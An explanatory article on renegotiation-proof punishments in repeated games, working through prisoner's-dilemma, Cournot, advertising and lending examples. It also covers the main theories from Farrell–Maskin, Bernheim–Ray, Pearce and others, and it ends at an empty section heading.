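# Renegotiation-proof punishment: what happens to a threat when both sides would rather forgive

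## Why would both sides cancel a punishment they had announced?

In game theory, a punishment is renegotiation-proof if the players would not agree to cancel it when the time came to carry it out. The idea comes from the study of long relationships in which each side could gain for a while by cheating, such as those between two firms that keep their prices high together or two countries with a trade agreement. Often no court will enforce the arrangement, and each side keeps to it because it expects cheating to bring retaliation. But retaliation tends to hurt both sides. A price war costs both firms money, including the firm that did nothing wrong, so once it has begun, both would gain by ending it. A firm that expects a quick peace has less reason to fear the war, and so less reason to keep its prices up.

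Economists began working on this problem in the 1980s. Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) gave it the form that much later work has used. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently developed the same basic idea and published it the same year.

### Repeated games and the prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of a long relationship is a repeated game. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, the same players play the same game, called the stage game, in every period. Only information links one period to the next, as each player can see what the others did earlier and choose accordingly.

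The stage game is a prisoner's dilemma with Farrell and Maskin's payoffs. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. So if the players meet only once, both defect and each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, which means it is the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

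If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since both expect this, cooperating in the round before earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Ray (2006) notes in *Repeated Games* that constant defection is then the only equilibrium. Cooperation therefore needs a game with no known last round, and the standard model has infinitely many rounds.

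Comparing endless streams of payoffs takes a discount factor, written δ. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9 a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 in the period after that is worth 0.81. Patient players have a δ close to 1. A player who gets 2 in every period has a discounted total of 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 at δ = 0.9 and hard to compare with the numbers in the table. Economists therefore multiply the total by (1 − δ) and call the result the average payoff:

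average payoff = (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

where u₁ is the payoff in period 1, u₂ the payoff in period 2, and so on. Receiving 2 in every period now counts as 2. The average payoff also splits in a convenient way. It equals (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the average payoff of everything from tomorrow onward.

### Grim trigger

The best-known threat in this game is grim trigger, a strategy in which a player cooperates until the first deviation and defects forever after. A deviation is any break from the expected course of play for a short-term gain, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting.

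Suppose both players follow grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating gets an average payoff of 2. A player who defects gets 3 today and 0 in every later period, because both players defect from then on, so the average payoff is 3(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3. The threat therefore deters defection at δ = 0.5, where defecting gives an average of 1.5, but not at δ = 0.2, where it gives 2.4.

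Once somebody has defected and the endless defection has begun, neither player, acting alone, wants to stop punishing. A player who cooperates for one period while the other defects gets −1 instead of 0, and future play doesn't change. Checking one-period departures is enough because, in a game with discounting, if any plan of departures is profitable, some one-period departure is profitable too. *Repeated Games*, a lecture summary from the London School of Economics, contains a proof.

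The threshold of 1/3 depends on how much the punishment hurts. In Ray's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors get 1 each instead of 0, while the payoffs against a cooperating opponent are the same, so cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/2. Harsher punishments can deter less patient players, which is why the theory of repeated games uses severe ones so often. Some evidence suggests that real players respond to such conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it.

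### The renegotiation objection

A threat deters only if the other side believes it, but a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the player making it would not carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that Nash equilibrium is insensitive to what would happen off the path of play, in situations that the players' own strategies prevent from arising. The punishment behind a successful threat is off the path of play because it never has to be carried out.

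*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives a simple example. A monopolist earns 300 as long as a rival stays out of its market. If the rival enters and the monopolist shares the market, the rival gets 40 and the monopolist 50. If the monopolist starts a price war instead, the rival loses 10 and the monopolist gets 0. The monopolist would like to announce a price war in advance, because a rival who believed the announcement would stay out. But once the rival has entered, the monopolist will share the market, since 50 is better than 0. The rival can predict this, so it enters.

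The standard way to exclude such bluffs is to require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by deviating alone after any history, including during a punishment. The monopolist's price war fails this test. Grim trigger passes it whenever δ is at least 1/3, since a player who stops punishing while the other continues gets only −1.

Farrell and Maskin object that players who can talk can act together. After a defection, grim trigger prescribes a continuation worth 0 to each player, but both know that returning to cooperation would be worth 2 to each. The punishment is Pareto-dominated, meaning worse for every player than some available alternative, and it hurts the innocent player as much as the guilty one. In a short companion article, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin imagine the injured player proposing to overlook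 the defection "just this once", an offer the defector would gain by accepting.

A player who expects to be forgiven gets 3 from defecting today and, after the reconciliation, 2 in every later period. The average payoff is 3(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3 − δ, which exceeds the 2 from cooperating for every δ below 1. A moderately patient player would cooperate if the punishment were in force, but when forgiveness is certain, even an extremely patient player gains by defecting.

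Farrell and Maskin explain why players might not stick to a punishment they agreed on in advance, starting from an assumption economists often make. Repeated games have a great many equilibria, some good for the players and some terrible, and in applications economists usually assume that the players settle on a good one. That assumption makes most sense if the players talk before they start and pick an equilibrium that is not worse for both than an available alternative. But if they can do this before the first period, it is hard to see why they couldn't do it again after a defection. They could still hold the belief that made cooperation possible at the start, that each will cooperate if the other does.

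Farrell and Maskin allow history to decide which of several continuations the players follow, as long as none of these is worse for both players than another. This condition leads to their definition of weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Under it, the players are not bound by an old agreement that both want to abandon. A stricter rule would stop the past from influencing play at all, on the grounds that nobody can change it, but then no threat could work and repetition would be useless.

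The objection to grim trigger is weakest in assuming that the players can talk after a deviation and trust what they agree. If they can't, the threat in grim trigger remains credible. In many relationships, though, it would be odd to assume that they can't talk. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, give the example of a parent who catches a child lying and threatens never to believe the child again. No parent wants to carry out this threat, because both are worse off if nobody listens to the child, and the two are free to talk. The paper is about experts who repeatedly advise decision-makers. In that setting, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give the decision-maker their best payoff, but once the two sides can renegotiate, they can't reach any outcome close to it.

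### Ray's two-period example

The loss is hard to locate exactly in an infinite game. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, isolates it in a game with three actions per player that is played only twice.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players met only once, they could not sustain (4, 4), because a player who switches from A to B while the other plays A gets 5. The outcomes (3, 3) and (1, 1) are both stable, because a player who switches alone drops to 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, a known last round prevents cooperation in every round. This game differs because its last round has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the players can choose between them based on what happened earlier.

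Suppose the players agree to play A in period one, then B in period two if both kept to the agreement and C if either did not. Keeping to the agreement gives each player a discounted total of 4 + 3δ. Cheating gives 5 in period one and 1 in period two, for a total of 5 + δ. The agreement therefore holds when 4 + 3δ ≥ 5 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. It is subgame-perfect because neither player would depart alone from (1, 1) in period two, and no other equilibrium of the two-period game is better for the players.

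Now suppose the players can talk again before period two. One of them has cheated, and the plan calls for (1, 1). Both would rather have (3, 3), which is equally stable, and the cheating is already in the past. They therefore agree on (3, 3), as they would have if nobody had cheated, so period two is worth 3 to each of them whatever happens in period one. Keeping to the agreement gives a player 4 + 3δ and cheating gives 5 + 3δ, so cheating is better by 1 at every discount factor. The players can no longer sustain (4, 4), and the best they can do is (3, 3) in both periods, for a total of 3 + 3δ each.

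Each player has lost 1 in the first period and gained nothing in the second. At δ = 0.8, for example, each player's total falls from 6.4 to 5.4. The paradox in the theory of renegotiation is that both players would be better off if they could make the second conversation impossible, even though it gives them an extra option, they use it only when it benefits both, and nobody deceives anybody. The conversation helps them only after someone has cheated, but the prospect of it hurts them at the beginning, when each player decides whether cheating is safe.

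### Joint forgiveness and the reluctant punisher

Renegotiation differs from the problem people often describe with threats, which is that the punisher will shirk because punishing is unpleasant. Rasmusen's monopolist has this shirking problem. Repeated games offer a good remedy for shirking, but that remedy does not prevent renegotiation.

Ray's notes on repeated games illustrate this with a simplified duopoly taken from the economist Dilip Abreu. Two firms each choose a low, medium or high output. If both choose low, the price stays high and each earns 10. A firm that switches to medium while the other stays low earns 15. If both choose high, they flood the market and each loses 15. The firms agree to keep output low and, if either cheats, to flood the market together for one period before returning to low output.

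When it is time for the flood, each firm would prefer that only the other took part, because cutting its own output to low for that period would earn it 0 instead of losing 15. A further rule therefore restarts the flood in the next period if either firm fails to do its part. Take δ = 0.8. Going through with the flood has an average payoff of 0.2 × (−15) + 0.8 × 10 = 5. Holding back earns 0 now but postpones the flood to the next period, for an average payoff of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, so each firm does its part. The threat also deters the initial cheating, which has an average payoff of 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, compared with 10 for honest low output. In this game the scheme works for any δ of at least 3/5.

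If the two firms meet just before the flood, both prefer to cancel it, because carrying out the punishment is worth 5 to each and cancelling it is worth 10. The rule that restarts the flood doesn't stop them, because only the two firms could enforce it and they have just agreed to ignore it. A firm that expects such a meeting gets 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 from cheating, more than the 10 it gets from honesty, so the threat no longer deters it.

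In the prisoner's dilemma, an injured player may be unwilling to give up a punishment alone but prefer that both players give it up together. Under grim trigger, the injured player gets 0 by punishing, −1 by giving up the punishment alone, and 2 if both return to cooperation. Cancelling the punishment together requires both players' consent. The defector will nearly always be willing, so the outcome depends on the injured player, who gains by agreeing under grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin conclude that renegotiation need not end cooperation, since some punishments do not hurt the injured player.

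## Which punishments would the injured side refuse to cancel?

After a deviation, the players' original plan prescribes a continuation equilibrium, which is how they will play from then on. The plan also contains other continuations, such as the one they would be following if nobody had deviated. Players who can talk will compare them. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than another.

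Grim trigger fails this test because both players would rather return to cooperation than defect forever. Constant defection passes because it has only one continuation, so the plan contains nothing better to switch to. For the same reason, repeating a one-shot Nash equilibrium forever is WRP in any game. It is therefore easy to find a WRP equilibrium, but harder to work out how much cooperation such an equilibrium can support.

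### A condition on punishments

Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs the players want to sustain. Each must be above that player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, since a player who defects never gets less.

To punish player i, the players switch to an action pair aⁱ, which prescribes one action for each of them. Write gⱼ(aⁱ) for what the other player, j, gets from this pair. Write cᵢ(aⁱ) for the most player i could get by resisting, which means choosing the best reply to j's action instead of the prescribed one. Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 states that the payoffs v₁ and v₂ are WRP for every δ close enough to 1 if each player i has a punishing pair aⁱ with

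cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

A deviator who resists the punishment in every period must end up with less than they would get under the agreement, and the punisher must get at least as much as they would under the agreement.

The proof builds an equilibrium out of these pairs:

1. The players follow the agreement for as long as nobody deviates.
2. If player i deviates, they play aⁱ for a set number of periods and then return to the agreement.
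3. If player i resists during the punishment, the count starts again from the beginning.
4. If player j fails to carry out the punishment, player i is off the hook and j's own punishment begins.

The punishment must be long enough to wipe out the gain from a single deviation. For very patient players, t periods are enough if t × gᵢ(aⁱ) + M < (t + 1) × vᵢ, where M is the largest payoff player i can get in any one period. The punishment must also be short enough that player i would rather submit to it than resist forever, which is worth cᵢ(aⁱ).

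During the punishment, each player's average payoff from then on combines the punishment payoff and the agreed payoff, with more weight on the agreed payoff as the end approaches. The deviator's average payoff therefore rises towards vᵢ, while the injured player's falls towards vⱼ, or stays level if gⱼ(aⁱ) equals vⱼ. Skipping the rest of the punishment would help the deviator and either hurt the injured player or leave them no better off, so the injured player has no reason to agree.

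If gⱼ(aⁱ) equals vⱼ, the injured player is indifferent between punishing and forgiving. The equilibrium still counts as WRP, because the definition assumes that players renegotiate only if both strictly gain. But an indifferent player might be easy to persuade, so a punishment is more convincing if the injured player does better by punishing than by forgiving.

The conditions are also almost necessary. If v₁ and v₂ are WRP at any discount factor, punishing pairs like these must exist, except that cᵢ(aⁱ) may equal vᵢ. To see why, we can pick the continuation of a WRP equilibrium that is worst for player 1, breaking ties in favor of player 2. Player 2 must get at least v₂ from it, or both players would rather return to the agreement. Player 2 also can't be losing at first in return for a later reward. If player 1 gained from skipping ahead to the reward, both players would do so. Otherwise,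 the later stretch would be just as bad for player 1 and better for player 2, so we would have picked it instead. Finally, player 1 can't get more than v₁ by resisting. If it could, it would resist, because nothing worse could follow.

### Penance in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 punishes player 1 by defecting while player 1 cooperates. Player 1 then gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. Player 1 could resist by defecting, but would get only 0. In a penance punishment, player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects for a set time, and then both cooperate again.

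With one period of penance, the deviator gets −1 and then 2 in every later period. The average payoff from the start of the penance is

(1 − δ)(−1) + δ × 2 = 3δ − 1.

Under the punishment, the injured player gets 3 in the first period and 2 in every later period, for an average of 3 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. Forgiving would give an average of 2, which is less whenever δ is below 1. The injured player therefore refuses to forgive, and the deviator has nothing to offer in return for forgiveness.

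The deviator must also be willing to do the penance. Submitting gives an average payoff of 3δ − 1. Resisting gives 0 today and the same penance tomorrow, for an average of δ(3δ − 1). Submitting is at least as good when (1 − δ)(3δ − 1) ≥ 0, which holds when δ ≥ 1/3.

The threat must deter the original defection as well. Defecting brings 3 today and the penance tomorrow, so cooperation holds when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1).

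This inequality also reduces to (1 − δ)(3δ − 1) ≥ 0, so the threshold for δ is 1/3, the same as under grim trigger.

| δ | Deviator's value when penance starts | Value of defecting and then doing penance | Injured player's value when penance starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.32 | 2.8 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.83 | 2.1 |

Cooperation is worth 2, so a player gains by defecting at δ = 0.2 but not at 0.5 or 0.9. One period of penance is a mild punishment for patient players. At δ = 0.9, a defector ends up with 1.83, compared with 0.3 under grim trigger.

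The players can make the threat harsher by lengthening the penance. If it lasts T periods, the deviator's value at the start is 3δᵀ − 1, and the deviator submits as long as this is not negative. At δ = 0.9, the penance can last up to ten periods. With ten periods, a player who defects gets about 0.34, nearly as little as under grim trigger, and the injured player's value at the start of the penance rises to about 2.65. A longer penance therefore makes the injured player less willing to forgive, unlike a longer stretch of mutual defection, which gives both players more reason to stop.

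When Farrell first proposed renegotiation-proofness in 1983, he conjectured that constant defection was the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that would satisfy it. Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986, published 1989) disproved this. It showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimax payoff, using punishments that the punisher always profits from carrying out. In their short companion article, Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with the finding that mutual cooperation is renegotiation-proof for exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. The same holds in Ray's version of the game, where one period of penance and grim trigger both require δ ≥ 1/2.

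Penance resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's previous move, but they lead to different play after a deviation. If both players follow tit-for-tat and one defects, the injured player defects in the next period. The original defector copies that defection one period later, and they keep taking turns defecting. Under penance, both players treat the injured player's defection as deserved, so the original defector doesn't retaliate and cooperation resumes.

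Some people in laboratories may play this way. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, named the strategy with one period of penance Payback and looked for it in data from an earlier experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They estimated that 17% of players used it in the treatment where choices always took effect as intended. When they added Payback to the candidate strategies, the estimated share using tit-for-tat fell from 14% to zero. But with a shorter list of strategies, a model that included only tit-for-tat fitted the choices about as well as one that included only Payback, so the data don't distinguish well between the two.

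### Games where renegotiation limits cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to renegotiation-proof punishment. Farrell and Maskin point out that a single action pair both holds the deviator to the minimax payoff and gives the injured player more than any agreement could. In most games, a punishment severe enough to deter one player also hurts the other.

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Farrell and Maskin take a case with no production costs and a price of 2 − x, where x is total output. The firms' joint profit is highest, at 1, when they produce 1 in total. If they could not renegotiate, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any division of that profit that gave each a positive share.

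Suppose firm 1 cheats. As a punishment, firm 1 produces nothing while firm 2 produces q, so firm 2 earns q(2 − q). If firm 1 defies the punishment and plays its best reply to q, it earns (2 − q)²/4.

An equal split is easy to protect. If q = 1, firm 2 earns the whole joint profit of 1, twice its usual share. If this lasts one period, firm 1, the deviator, earns 0 in that period and 1/2 in each later one, for an average of δ/2. One period is enough when δ ≥ 1/2, because the average is then at least the 1/4 that firm 1 could get by resisting forever.

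But a very unequal split can make the injured firm want to cancel the punishment. Suppose the agreement gives firm 1 only 0.05 and firm 2 the other 0.95. Firm 1 has so little to lose that firm 2 must produce more than about 1.55 to make resistance unattractive. At that output the price is so low that firm 2 earns less than 0.7 during the punishment. Firm 2 would rather forgive and go back to 0.95, so firm 1 can cheat without being punished.

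Each firm must get more than 1/9 of the collusive profit. If firm 1's share were 1/9, firm 2 would have to produce 4/3 to punish it. Firm 1 would then earn 1/9 if it resisted, and firm 2 would earn exactly 8/9 if firm 1 accepted the punishment, which is no more than firm 2 gets from colluding. Renegotiation therefore rules out the most lopsided splits but not the even ones, because punishing a firm with very little to lose wouldn't earn the other firm more than collusion does.

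Even a wasteful punishment can survive renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin show this with a game in which two firms choose high, low or "dirty" advertising, where dirty advertising uses a rival's high profile against that rival.

| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 high | Firm 2 dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 low** | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 high** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Firm 1 dirty** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

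The firms' combined payoff is highest when one advertises high and the other stays low, and by taking turns they can get about 1.5 each. Firm 1's punishment is to advertise high while firm 2 plays dirty. Their combined payoff drops from 3 to 0, but firm 2 gets 2, which is more than its usual 1.5. Firm 1 could get at most 0 by resisting. Patient firms can use such punishments to support any feasible agreement that gives each of them more than 0 and less than 2. A firm that got more than 2 from an agreement would lose by carrying out any punishment strong enough to deter its rival.

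In Farrell and Maskin's version of stone-paper-scissors, the possibility of renegotiation prevents any cooperation. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and if both players pick the same thing, both get 0. In the only one-shot equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal odds and gets 1/3 on average. The players could get about 1/2 each by avoiding ties and taking turns to win, but no weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium gives them more than 1/3, however patient they are.

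A player can't win often without being predictable. Suppose player 2 is punishing player 1, and player 2's most likely choice is stone, with probability 0.6. Player 1 can resist by always choosing paper, which wins 60% of the time. Player 2 can't win more often than that, whatever player 1 does, because no choice has a probability above 0.6. So the punisher never gets more than the deviator could get by resisting. By Theorem 1's conditions, v₁ must then be at least as large as v₂. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that v₂ is at least as large as v₁, so the two payoffs are equal.

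This is true of every continuation, not only of the equilibrium as a whole. If all continuations give the players equal payoffs and none is worse for both than another, they must all be worth the same. A player who deviates then faces the same future as one who doesn't, so there is no punishment to deter deviation, and the players can only repeat the one-shot equilibrium forever.

### Efficient equilibria in most two-player games

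Stone-paper-scissors is a rare exception. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that a generic two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient WRP equilibrium if the players are patient enough. An equilibrium is efficient if no feasible outcome would be better for both players. "Generic" means that the result holds for almost every table of payoffs. A table that has such an equilibrium still has one after any small enough change in its numbers, and a table that lacks one, such as stone-paper-scissors, gains one after some arbitrarily small change.

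The proof considers all the efficient agreements, from the one that most favours player 2 to the one that most favours player 1. A player who gets most of the benefit has a lot to lose and is easy to punish, while the other player is hard to punish. For each agreement, Evans and Maskin construct a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and use its value to measure this imbalance. The value has opposite signs at the two ends of the range and is zero at some agreement in between, where both players have punishments of the kind Theorem 1 requires. Most of the rest of the proof shows that the strict version of the conditions holds for generic games.

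The theorem guarantees that at least one efficient agreement can be sustained, but not necessarily the one the players would have liked. In the Cournot example, a firm with enough bargaining power to demand 95% of the profit would have to settle for less. The patience required varies from game to game, and the theorem gives no upper bound on it below δ = 1. The equilibrium is efficient as long as nobody deviates, but the punishments may be wasteful.

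Farrell and Maskin could extend their proofs to three or more players, but they doubted that their definitions were still the right ones. In a larger group, some players might make a new deal without the others.

### The gap in the 1989 proof

Günther (2017) identified a mistake in the proof of Theorem 1 in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*. It concerns agreements that the players can't reach by repeating a single action pair. They have to vary their actions over time so that the payoffs average out to v₁ and v₂, without ever reaching a point where both would like to skip ahead. Farrell and Maskin's method for this step assumes that the players can produce certain payoffs by randomising separately, but in some games they could produce them only with a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that both can see.

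Günther's counterexample is a game with two actions per player. One cell gives the players (2, 2), the diagonally opposite cell gives them (4, 0), and the other two give both players 0. With a shared coin, the players could divide their time between the two good cells. If each tosses a separate coin, they land on a cell where both get 0 half the time. For a target of (2.5, 1), Günther found punishing pairs that meet the conditions of Theorem 1, but the 1989 construction can't be completed from them.

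Günther's working paper replaces the faulty step and keeps the original conditions. The journal version by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), also titled *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, gives a correct proof under slightly more demanding conditions. Neither the penance punishment nor the Cournot example depends on the faulty step, because in both the players reach the agreed payoffs by doing the same thing in every period.

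### Strong renegotiation-proofness

WRP is a weak requirement because it compares an equilibrium's continuations only with one another. Two players who defect forever satisfy it, since their plan contains no better continuation to switch to. But if they can talk, they could notice that cooperation backed by penance is also WRP and would give them 2 each. The definition doesn't explain why they would keep defecting.

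Farrell and Maskin therefore call a WRP equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than some other WRP equilibrium. Players may now consider any WRP plan during a punishment, including one they had never discussed.

Constant defection fails this test if the players are patient, but penance passes. The payoffs during a penance are always a mixture of (−1, 3) and (2, 2), and no feasible outcome is better for both players than such a mixture, so any new plan that helps the deviator hurts the injured player. For δ close to 1, the SRP payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are exactly the efficient ones that give both players more than 0.

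In the Cournot duopoly, the stricter standard narrows the range of possible agreements. To hold firm 1 to a share close to 1/9, firm 2 had to produce 4/3, which wasted some profit because it exceeds the output that maximises joint profit. Both firms would now switch to another WRP equilibrium that avoids the waste. If firm 2 must avoid the waste, it can produce only 1, and firm 1 can earn 1/4 by resisting. Each firm must therefore get more than 1/4 of the collusive profit.

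But waste doesn't always rule out an SRP equilibrium. In the advertising game, dirty advertising destroys value, but it gives the injured firm 2, and no WRP equilibrium can give a firm more than that. After the punishment, the firms move to the efficient agreement that gives the injured firm 2 and the deviator 1, instead of returning to their original split. So the injured firm gets 2 from the start of the punishment onward, and the deviator has nothing better to offer it. For δ close to 1, the efficient agreements between (1, 2) and (2, 1) are all SRP.

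Some games have no SRP equilibrium. One is the Bertrand duopoly, where two firms compete on price and the one with the lower price takes the whole market. Collusion therefore depends on punishing a cheat with randomly chosen prices. Farrell and Maskin report that for every δ close enough to 1, each WRP equilibrium of this game has a continuation that both firms would abandon for some other WRP equilibrium. That other equilibrium also has a continuation they would both abandon.

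A game may have no SRP equilibrium because the standard is too strict, not because no threat in the game could work. An equilibrium fails to be SRP if both players would rather switch to any other WRP equilibrium, even one they would later abandon. If a deviator proposes such a switch, the injured player has good reason to doubt that the new plan will last. Farrell and Maskin accept this criticism, and both they and Bernheim and Ray proposed definitions that fall between WRP and SRP.

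## Does the answer depend on how renegotiation is modelled?

Under weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP), players who reconsider a punishment compare it only with other continuations of their own plan. Under strong renegotiation-proofness (SRP), they compare it with every WRP equilibrium. Other theories use different rules for which alternatives the players can credibly switch to after a deviation.

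### Consistent sets

Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, compare whole sets of equilibria. As Farrell and Maskin explain in a survey of related work, each set must include every continuation of its own equilibria and satisfy the WRP condition that no equilibrium in the set is worse for both players than another. One set directly dominates a second if some equilibrium in the first is better for both players than some equilibrium in the second. The first dominates the second if a chain of direct dominations leads from the first to the second. A set is consistent if it dominates every set that dominates it.

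Suppose the players' plan comes from a set P and calls for a punishment, and the deviator proposes a plan from another set, Q, that both would prefer. The injured player can reply that Q won't last, because it also contains a continuation that both would want to leave for a plan in P. If P is consistent, a reply of this kind is always available, although the argument may have to go through several other sets. Bernheim and Ray proved that a consistent set always exists, which is not true of SRP equilibria. But the injured player's reply may not convince anyone, because if Q is consistent too, the deviator can make the same argument against P.

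An equilibrium that satisfies Farrell and Maskin's own compromise, relatively strong renegotiation-proofness, also always exists. They look for a group of WRP equilibria and an equilibrium in which, at no point, would both players do better by switching to a member of the group. The group must be as large as possible, meaning that if any more WRP equilibria were added, no equilibrium would meet this condition.

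Ray has a more basic doubt about WRP. Suppose the players expect tomorrow's play to come from a set of two equilibria, one better for player 1 and the other better for player 2. They can reward or punish today's actions by which equilibrium they play tomorrow. This may let them support an outcome today that both prefer to either equilibrium, and then the set no longer describes how they would play.

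In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bernheim and Ray found that for some intermediate discount factors only cyclic behaviour is consistent.

### Ray's lender and borrower

A lending example in Ray's notes shows how such a cycle can arise. The relationship has a known last period, so the players can work backwards from it, at each step discarding any plan that is worse for both than another available plan.

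In a numerical version of the example, a lender charges 10% interest and chooses which of two projects the borrower invests in. Project A earns the borrower 70% and project B earns 15%, while the lender gets the same interest from both. A borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty of 110. Project B can use at most 120, and the players don't discount the future.

In the last period the borrower repays only if the debt is no more than 110, so the largest safe loan is 100. One period earlier, the lender can also threaten to choose project B next time if the borrower defaults, which would cost the borrower 55 on a loan of 100. This raises the total cost of defaulting from 110 to 165, and the largest safe loan rises to 150. The threat survives renegotiation because the lender would earn the same interest from either project and so would gain nothing by cancelling it.

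Another period earlier, the threat stops working. Carrying it out would mean choosing project B when the next loan would be 150, but B can use only 120. The lender would have to lend less and earn less interest, so both sides would prefer to forgive the default and use project A. That leaves only the fixed penalty to deter default, so the largest safe loan is 100 again. One period before that, the threat works because project B can use the full loan of 100. Over six periods the loans are 150, 100, 150, 100, 150 and 100.

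If project B can use larger sums, then counting back from the end, the loans may build up over several steps before they drop. Nobody defaults and the projects never change. Lending collapses because the next loan is so large that any punishment for the borrower would also hurt the lender. In Ray's example, these periodic collapses are the only renegotiation-proof outcome.

The example depends on a lender who is exactly indifferent between the projects, which is unusual. Farrell and Maskin report that Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna found that renegotiation-proof payoffs become efficient in almost all finitely repeated games as the number of rounds grows. Lending itself does not require breakdowns either. In *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, Kletzer and Wright (1995) model loans between sovereign parties in which the only punishments are renegotiation-proof changes in future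 payments, and these are enough to keep everyone cooperating.

### Pearce's objection and equal bargaining power

If two players cancel a punishment and go back to cooperating, their cooperation depends on the threat they just cancelled, and they would presumably cancel it again after the next defection. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, concludes that players will not switch to an equilibrium if, after some history, they would all want to make the same switch again. A plan may therefore include a punishment that is bad for both players, unless some other self-enforcing plan avoids anything so bad after every history. Farrell and Maskin report that the loss from this form of renegotiation disappears as players become very patient.

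Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1989), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, develop this idea for symmetric games, assuming that the players have equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a continuation that gives them less than any player would ever get under some other self-enforcing agreement. They call a solution that withstands these objections a consistent bargaining equilibrium.

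In the prisoner's dilemma, this standard can reverse the results of WRP. Suppose δ = 0.5 and the players don't randomise. Grim trigger leaves both players with 0 after a defection. Either can object, because a milder agreement, in which both players defect for one round after a defection and then cooperate again, also deters defection. This punishment is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 to each player. A player who defects gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, which is no better than cooperating.

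No agreement can guarantee both players more than 1 at all times. To average more than 1 each, they must sometimes cooperate in the same round. In such a round, at least one of them expects no more than 2 from cooperating. That player would get more than 2 by defecting if the punishment were worth more than 1.

So neither player can object to the round of mutual defection, although both would rather skip it. But a deviator can object to penance, which would leave them with only 0.5. WRP gives the opposite result, allowing penance and ruling out mutual defection. In the journal version, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993) show that, under modest assumptions, if players observe each other's moves perfectly, the solutions are strongly symmetric, meaning that both players do the same thing after every history, so penance is excluded.

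### Norms that outlast an offer to drop them

The theories above assume that an agreement loses its force once both players decide to abandon it. In work from the late 1980s that Farrell and Maskin survey, Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim assumed instead that the original plan remains a social norm and that any player can insist on returning to it at any time.

In DeMarzo's model, a renegotiation works only if everyone involved prefers the new plan now and at every later point. This condition removes most of the effect of renegotiation. In every game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. In two-player games where no single outcome is best for both, they can also sustain the inefficient outcomes above that level.

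In Asheim's version, a player may refuse forgiveness because it is dangerous. Suppose player 1 has defected and the norm now requires both players to defect, but they agree to cooperate instead. If player 2 then defects while player 1 cooperates, player 1 gets −1 instead of the 0 from the planned punishment. Player 2 can then insist on returning to the norm. Under the norm, the players' joint departure from the punishment counts as a simultaneous deviation and goes unpunished. Player 1 can foresee this and so has reason to refuse the deal.

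### Penalising the player who proposes forgiveness

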